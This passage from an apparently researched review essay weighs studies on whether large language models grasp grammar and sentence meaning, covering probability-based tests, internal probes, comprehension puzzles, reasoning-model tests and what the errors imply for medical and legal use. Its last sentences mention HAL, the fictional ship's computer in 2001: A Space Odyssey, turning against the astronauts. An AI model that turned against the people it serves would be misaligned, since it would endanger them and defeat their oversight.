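Leivada's group also objects to calling models human-like without testing humans. Hu and colleagues did use human data, but they compared people's judgments with models' probabilities, and nobody can directly observe the probability that a person's mind assigns to a sentence. Leivada's group therefore alleges a double standard, because people had to judge single sentences while the models only had to rank pairs.

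The charge is fair as a criticism of the word "human-like", but it is weaker as an objection to the method, because the same task can test different things in different learners. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgments about it. LLMs trained only to predict text seem to be in a similar position. Their probabilities reflect grammaticality, but they appear unable to answer questions about it. According to Lupyan, the ability to judge grammar separately from meaning appears after further training on small datasets, even when these contain no grammaticality judgments.

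Elena Callegari and Simonsen (2026) argue in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* that these tests cannot support conclusions about an LLM's competence. Linguists designed the tests to reveal human competence, and in their view LLMs do not acquire language as people do and have no competence in the human sense. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but studying one does not explain how the other stays up. On this view, a test can measure performance, such as ChatGPT-4 accepting about a third of the ungrammatical sentences in September 2023, but it cannot establish that the model has or lacks a speaker's knowledge of English.

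Dentella and colleagues had answered a related objection in 2023. They wrote that if critics may dismiss any test that works for humans as unsuitable for LLMs, nobody can refute the claim that LLMs have human-like language abilities. That is a good answer to people who make the claim, but it doesn't entitle Dentella and colleagues to say what the models have failed to learn. Callegari and Simonsen's argument is compatible with a model having some non-human kind of grammatical knowledge, which researchers would have to look for by other means.

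### Why probability mixes grammar with meaning

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why probability ranks pairs so well and sorts single sentences so badly. They treat every sentence as the expression of a message, with or without a grammatical error. Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express the message m, ε the probability of making an error, and K the number of different errors that are possible. Their assumptions then give, roughly,

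P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(same message, one error) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε/K.

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels the message and leaves K/ε. If people make an error in one sentence out of a hundred, and there are a hundred errors they could make, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as any one faulty version. This is why a minimal pair can isolate grammar. With two unrelated sentences, the messages don't cancel, so a faulty sentence will be more probable than a correct one if its message is more than 10,000 times as common. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely mention several moons.

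Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, they found that probability poorly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not paired. Leivada's failure to find a cut-off is therefore no evidence that the models lack grammar. She is still right that a probability cannot replace a grammaticality judgment.

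Her group's own experiment supports that narrower point. The paper first appeared in 2025 under a title that said probabilities "cannot distinguish" possible from impossible language; the revised version is called *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. "Impossible" here means breaking the rules of English, so this is a different question from whether models can learn impossible languages. The researchers took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways:

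- "cold beer" is grammatical but less frequent
- "water cold" is ungrammatical
- "cold tears" is pragmatically odd, since people don't normally want to drink tears
- "cold laptops" is semantically odd, since nobody can drink a laptop.

They wrote 50 sentences of each kind and measured how much each change raised surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) in eight open models of up to 32 billion parameters. If surprisal mainly reflected grammar, ungrammatical endings like "water cold" should have raised it most, but endings like "cold laptops" raised it more in all eight models. In seven models, surprisal did not differ significantly between ungrammatical and pragmatically odd endings, and in the eighth it was higher for the pragmatically odd ones. They compare the usual method to checking whether food is too salty by watching diners' faces, which works if salt is the only thing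 that can be wrong with the food.

All this fits the account of Hu and colleagues, since people rarely have reason to say they crave cold laptops. The experiment shows that a rise in surprisal alone is not enough to identify its cause, but it does not show that minimal pairs fail when the message stays the same. The authors acknowledge that they tested only one kind of grammatical error, a word order that is normal in Spanish, which may be in multilingual models' training data. They also concede to their opponents that the models reacted to every kind of violation, so Chomsky's statement that such systems are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible needs qualifying.

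### Looking inside the models

A language model might still represent grammaticality separately, even though its output probabilities mix it with everything else. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for such a representation with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on damaged copies made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled, using six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

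The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than probability did, even when the sentences did not come in pairs, which is the standard Leivada had asked for. It was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not simply measuring how likely a sentence is. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. Wang and colleagues scored it by how often it gave a random grammatical sentence a higher value than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.83 in Swedish with the largest model, compared with 0.66 for probability, but only 0.57 in Japanese with the smallest model, which was no better than probability.

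Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 open models. A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Li and Kim averaged the points for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then drew a line between the two averages. They classified a new sentence by its position along that line. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of other sentences. It beat chance by a clear margin on 13 percent of the sets with the smallest model and on 94 percent with the largest, which has 14 billion parameters.

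To rule out probability as the explanation, Li and Kim also fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability would then have classified probable new sentences as ungrammatical and improbable ones as grammatical, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. The signal also appeared at the word where a sentence goes wrong, but not at the word before.

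These findings count against the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to LLMs. They also make it hard to maintain Dentella and colleagues' 2023 claim that the models are insensitive to grammatical violations. But even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes classified only about two thirds of English sentences correctly. The researchers also located the distinction using sentences they had already labelled, and a model could contain it without drawing on it to answer a question or write a sentence. Li and Kim note that they have not yet connected the distinction to any representation of sentence structure, which in generative linguistics is what makes a sentence grammatical.

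## Do language models understand sentences, and what follows for trusting them?

In early work on machines and meaning, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) gave DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, prompts covering eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, negation and word order. Prompts for a dog chasing a man and for a man chasing a dog both produced a man and a dog, often with no sign of who was chasing whom. "The man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice" produced two people drinking orange juice. The program performed at or near chance on distinctions that young children make, and the researchers concluded that it lacked compositionality. They acknowledged that nobody has settled how many viewers must agree before a picture counts as correct. Marcus and Davis later cited a study by Colin Conwell and others in which DALL·E 3 still had trouble with relations and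 numbers.

Pictures are an indirect test of understanding, because a system might work out who is chasing whom and still draw it badly. Researchers can test a text model more directly by asking it who is chasing whom.

### Who deceived whom?

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested language models' comprehension with 40 short questions. In one, the text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy.

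To answer, a reader first splits the text at "and". The first clause is active, so John deceived Mary. The second is passive, so its subject, Lucy, is the victim, and "by Mary" names the deceiver. Mary therefore deceived Lucy, and the answer is yes. A reader who relied only on word order would see Lucy before the verb and Mary after it, take Lucy for the deceiver and answer no.

These questions don't ask about grammar, which critics of the earlier experiments had called a separate skill. The texts used common verbs, named three or five people, and contained no pronouns or negation. Half the questions had the answer yes and half no. The researchers put each question to seven models, including ChatGPT-4, Bard and Gemini, between December 2023 and February 2024. They asked it three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word, which gave 1,680 replies.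 They also collected 24,000 answers from 400 native speakers. (The abstract gives a total of 26,680, but these figures add up to 25,680.)

As a group, the models did not differ significantly from chance. The paper shows average human accuracy only in a chart, but its regression results allow an estimate. They are in log-odds, x, which convert to a probability by

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

For people in the open setting, x is 3.27, so p is about 0.96. For models, x is 3.51 lower, at −0.24, so p is about 0.44. The same conversion gives the other figures below. These figures are for a typical respondent and a typical question, so simple averages would differ somewhat.

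| | Open answers | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 96% | 95% |
| Models: correct | 44% | 69% |
| People: same answer all three times | 91% | 90% |
| Models: same answer all three times | 71% | 80% |

Tossing a coin would give the same answer three times for only 25 percent of questions, so the models were not answering at random. But they were clearly less consistent than people. Bard was the least consistent, at 66 percent, and Falcon was the most consistent, at 83 percent.

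### What the group average hides

ChatGPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time, and Falcon and Llama 2 were right 66 percent of the time, while Bard did significantly worse than chance. An average over such different systems depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. The best model matters most for deciding whether a system trained on text can learn to track who did what to whom, because one success would show that it is possible.

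The length of the answers mattered too, though part of that effect may come from the scoring. Models often wrote at length even when told to use one word, and the researchers then counted only the first relevant part. In the open setting, models had more chances to make mistakes. The researchers told Gemini that "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether anyone read to Franck. It replied at length that nobody could know without more information, such as what John was reading. The correct answer is yes, because John read to Franck.

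Some other answers are less clearly wrong. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the question was whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, and people tend to assume that a short puzzle mentions everything relevant. But the text doesn't rule out that someone kissed her, so a model that replies that the text doesn't give the answer may have understood the sentence. The scoring probably reduced this problem, because the researchers gave credit to open answers that contained no clear error.

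Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that LLMs should be judged by the best one. They point out that 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes, whereas ChatGPT-4 made some, so the best model did worse than the best people. But the other 349 people also made mistakes, and nobody would say that they don't understand English. A perfect score was also easier for a person, who gave 60 answers, than for a model, which gave 240. Someone with a 97 percent chance of getting each answer right has about a 16 percent chance of getting 60 right in a row, but less than one chance in a thousand of getting 240. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT-4 with ordinary people, though the model would probably still do worse, since its 83 percent is well below the estimate of 96 percent for people.

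Leivada and her co-authors infer from the errors that LLMs may lack a "compositional operator", a mechanism that combines the meanings of words as the grammar directs. The data do not support a stronger claim. A system that could not tell the deceiver from the deceived should get about half of the questions about who deceived whom right. ChatGPT-4 did much better, so it had some way of telling them apart, even if that was a shortcut that fails on certain sentences. Leivada and her co-authors attribute people's mistakes to limits on mental processing and differences in interpretation. They would need further evidence to rule out comparable explanations for the models' mistakes.

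### Testing a reasoning model

Murphy and colleagues aimed their 2025 tests of o3-mini-high partly at the claim by Ambridge and Blything that LLMs are "better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics". Many of their prompts would therefore suit a linguist better than an ordinary speaker. In one, the model judged 16 sentences and had to explain its verdicts. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, such as "Mike tries will win", but also three of the five that the authors consider grammatical. These three differ a good deal:

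- "We think that they expected that pictures of each other would be there" (slightly shortened) is fine if "each other" refers to "they". The model was wrong.
- "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" works if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot. The grammar allows this, but few readers would think of it, and the prompt asked about acceptability as well as grammaticality.
- "John likes Mary's picture of himself" breaks a rule found in many syntax textbooks, which requires "himself" to refer to someone within the phrase "Mary's picture of himself". Some speakers accept the sentence anyway. The model objected that "John" was too far away, which is roughly the textbook reason.

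The scoring of another prompt is also doubtful. When the researchers asked for a sentence that breaks a syntactic rule, the model produced "Who did who see?" They marked this as a failure because they consider the question grammatical. Generative linguists have usually treated such questions as violations, since English prefers "Who saw who?", and the authors concede that the model's answer had some merit.

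In a further test, the model sorted sentences into four levels of acceptability. The authors had taken ten partly acceptable sentences from the linguistics literature, and the model put only one in the right group. They also accepted its answers on two that it had called unacceptable for good reasons, which brought its score to three out of ten. It also failed to mark "The salmon was fast and delicious" as odd, though the sentence treats the salmon first as an animal and then as food. The model did well with clear violations but badly with borderline cases. The authors acknowledge that the sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison, so nobody knows how many ordinary speakers would have sorted the ten sentences correctly.

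The researchers also tested the model on strings built from one repeated word. It correctly handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", in which "to dog" means to follow. The first three words are the subject ("dogs that dogs follow"), the fourth is the main verb and the fifth is its object. The researchers then introduced "glart", an invented word that could mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The first five words follow the same pattern ("aliens that aliens please, please aliens"), but the sixth has no role, so the string is ungrammatical. The model accepted it, and also accepted a version with eight words.

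Futrell and Mahowald call this an unreasonable standard. Although they are professional linguists, they were unsure how to answer, because the prompt doesn't say whether the new verb takes an object or whether its subject is the one pleasing or the one being pleased. When they tried the question on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer but added that the answer might differ if the new verb reversed the subject and object roles of English "please".

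In the preprint of their reply, Futrell and Mahowald misquoted the string, leaving out one "glart"; the published version has all six words. The shorter string is also ungrammatical, because it lacks a plural verb for the main clause, so the correct answer is the same. They admit that they chose an especially fanciful prompt and don't generally endorse testing models with single questions. Their result shows that a newer model could answer this question, but not how reliably it answers others like it.

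### Using language and analysing it

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, in *Large Linguistic Models* (first circulated in 2023), took a more favourable view of LLMs as analysts of language. As Murphy and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4 recognised ambiguities and corrected mistakes in its own analyses. Without being asked, OpenAI's o1 also built centre-embedded sentences, which place one clause in the middle of another. Beguš and his co-authors took this as a sign that o1 had learned grammatical structure and not just which words tend to occur together.

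Murphy's group answers that o3-mini-high accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. The two findings are compatible, since writing such sentences is a different task from spotting a fault in one. People also did badly at spotting the missing verb in the 2023 study of grammaticality judgments.

The model also wrongly added a second "met" when the researchers told it to draw a syntactic tree for the sentence, though they concede that the drawing tool may have been at fault. Lupyan calls it absurd to infer from this error that LLMs lack the principles of language, since his five-year-old can't draw such trees either, yet uses language very well.

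Lupyan also tested the main charge, that these systems cannot separate structure from meaning, in an informal experiment. He asked adults and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. One of GPT-5's sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated its sentences about as meaningless as the human ones and did not reliably tell the two apart. The experiment was small, but it included the human comparison that the o3 tests lacked.

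Murphy and colleagues' prompts are a fair answer to anyone who thinks LLMs can replace linguists. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model has learned English, because most English speakers would struggle with them too.

### A wall in compositional reasoning?

Murphy and colleagues wrote that deep learning is hitting a "resilient wall", and that more computing power alone will not readily bring it to human-like compositional reasoning. Their choice of model makes this hard to support. They called o3-mini-high OpenAI's most sophisticated reasoning model, but the OpenAI announcement they quoted presents o3-mini as a small, low-cost model, and a small model's failures are weak evidence of what a larger one could do.

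Futrell and Mahowald use the term "As Good As It Gets Assumption" for mistaking a present limitation for a permanent one. Their historical example is a 1980s neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented sounds with units called Wickelphones, which Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised at length in 1988. The criticism was correct, but it applied only to that network, and later researchers continued using neural networks without Wickelphones.

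One of the failures behind the forecast involved the "glarts" string, but a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the intended answer about it. This single answer shows that the failure was not permanent, but it can't refute the forecast.

A model that solved hard reasoning problems might still lack human-like grammar, because it could reach the right answers while representing sentences quite differently from people. Mahowald and colleagues stress that reasoning and grammar are separate abilities in humans, so success at one does not measure the other. Such a model also would not refute the forecast as worded, because the forecast was about computing power alone and developers also change how they train their models. This restriction makes the forecast harder to refute but less informative.

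Leivada has not softened her view. *Machine yearning*, her 2026 commentary with Murphy and others, denies that LLMs have mastered syntax. It asks what they can have learned if they accept "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. The error is striking, but even if the models often made such errors, that would not show that they have learned no syntax.

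### From puzzles to patients and contracts

Leivada argues against trusting LLMs, first because they sound more reliable than they are. Dentella and colleagues note that people already use them for medical and legal questions. Chatbots give warnings on sensitive topics but often answer other questions without expressing doubt, so users may mistake fluent text for understanding.

*The Quo Vadis* gives examples of ChatGPT's mistakes from 2023. ChatGPT rejected an acceptable sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it took the socks to be part of the breakfast. After reading a text about the Ebola vaccine, it listed the World Health Organization among the developers of such vaccines, although the organisation only advises and monitors. Leivada and colleagues compare output of this kind to cookies made of 98 parts chocolate chips and 2 parts rat poison. The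 comparison is apt when a mistake could do serious harm and the reader can't tell which parts are wrong, but less apt for a programmer who can run the code or a lawyer who looks up every case.

They add that when developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders can name the risks but can't measure them properly. For instance, a model may score high on a published medical exam because the questions were in its training data, and the score would then be weak evidence of how the model will handle a new patient.

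It is harder to say whether the comprehension errors matter in such work. Suppose a contract states that the tenant must notify the landlord and that the guarantor must be notified by the landlord. Working out who has to notify the guarantor takes the same steps as working out who deceived Lucy. If a model had an 83 percent chance of reading each such clause correctly, and the errors were independent, it would have about an 84 percent chance of misreading at least one of ten such clauses. For a person with a 96 percent chance, the figure would be about 34 percent. Someone would need to check the work in both cases, but the need would be far greater with the model.

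This calculation assumes that error rates carry over from puzzles to contracts, and the study gives a reason to doubt it. Its authors explain how a model can answer specialist questions well and still fail simple ones by appealing to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines and vice versa. But if a model can do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, its failures on simple questions are a poor guide to its performance on specialist ones. A direct test would give the same models both the puzzles and real contracts or referral letters, and check whether the models that do badly on one do badly on the other. Neither the comprehension study nor the o3 tests did this.

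Unstable answers are a more immediate problem. If a patient asks the same question twice and gets opposite answers, at least one is wrong, but the patient can tell that something is wrong. Consistent errors are harder to catch, and the study found some of those too. Gemini was among the more stable models partly because it kept giving the same wrong answers. Asking again is therefore a useful check, but a repeated answer may still be wrong.

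These are reasons to measure how often a model makes mistakes in its intended job. Its error rate may not depend on whether it understands language as people do. People trust pocket calculators without needing them to understand anything, and they double-check work even by colleagues who understand it well.

*Machine yearning* ends by advising readers to hesitate before trusting HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is an odd choice for an argument about grammar, since it speaks and understands English perfectly. The astronauts are in danger because HAL turns against them, which a comprehension test would not have predicted.
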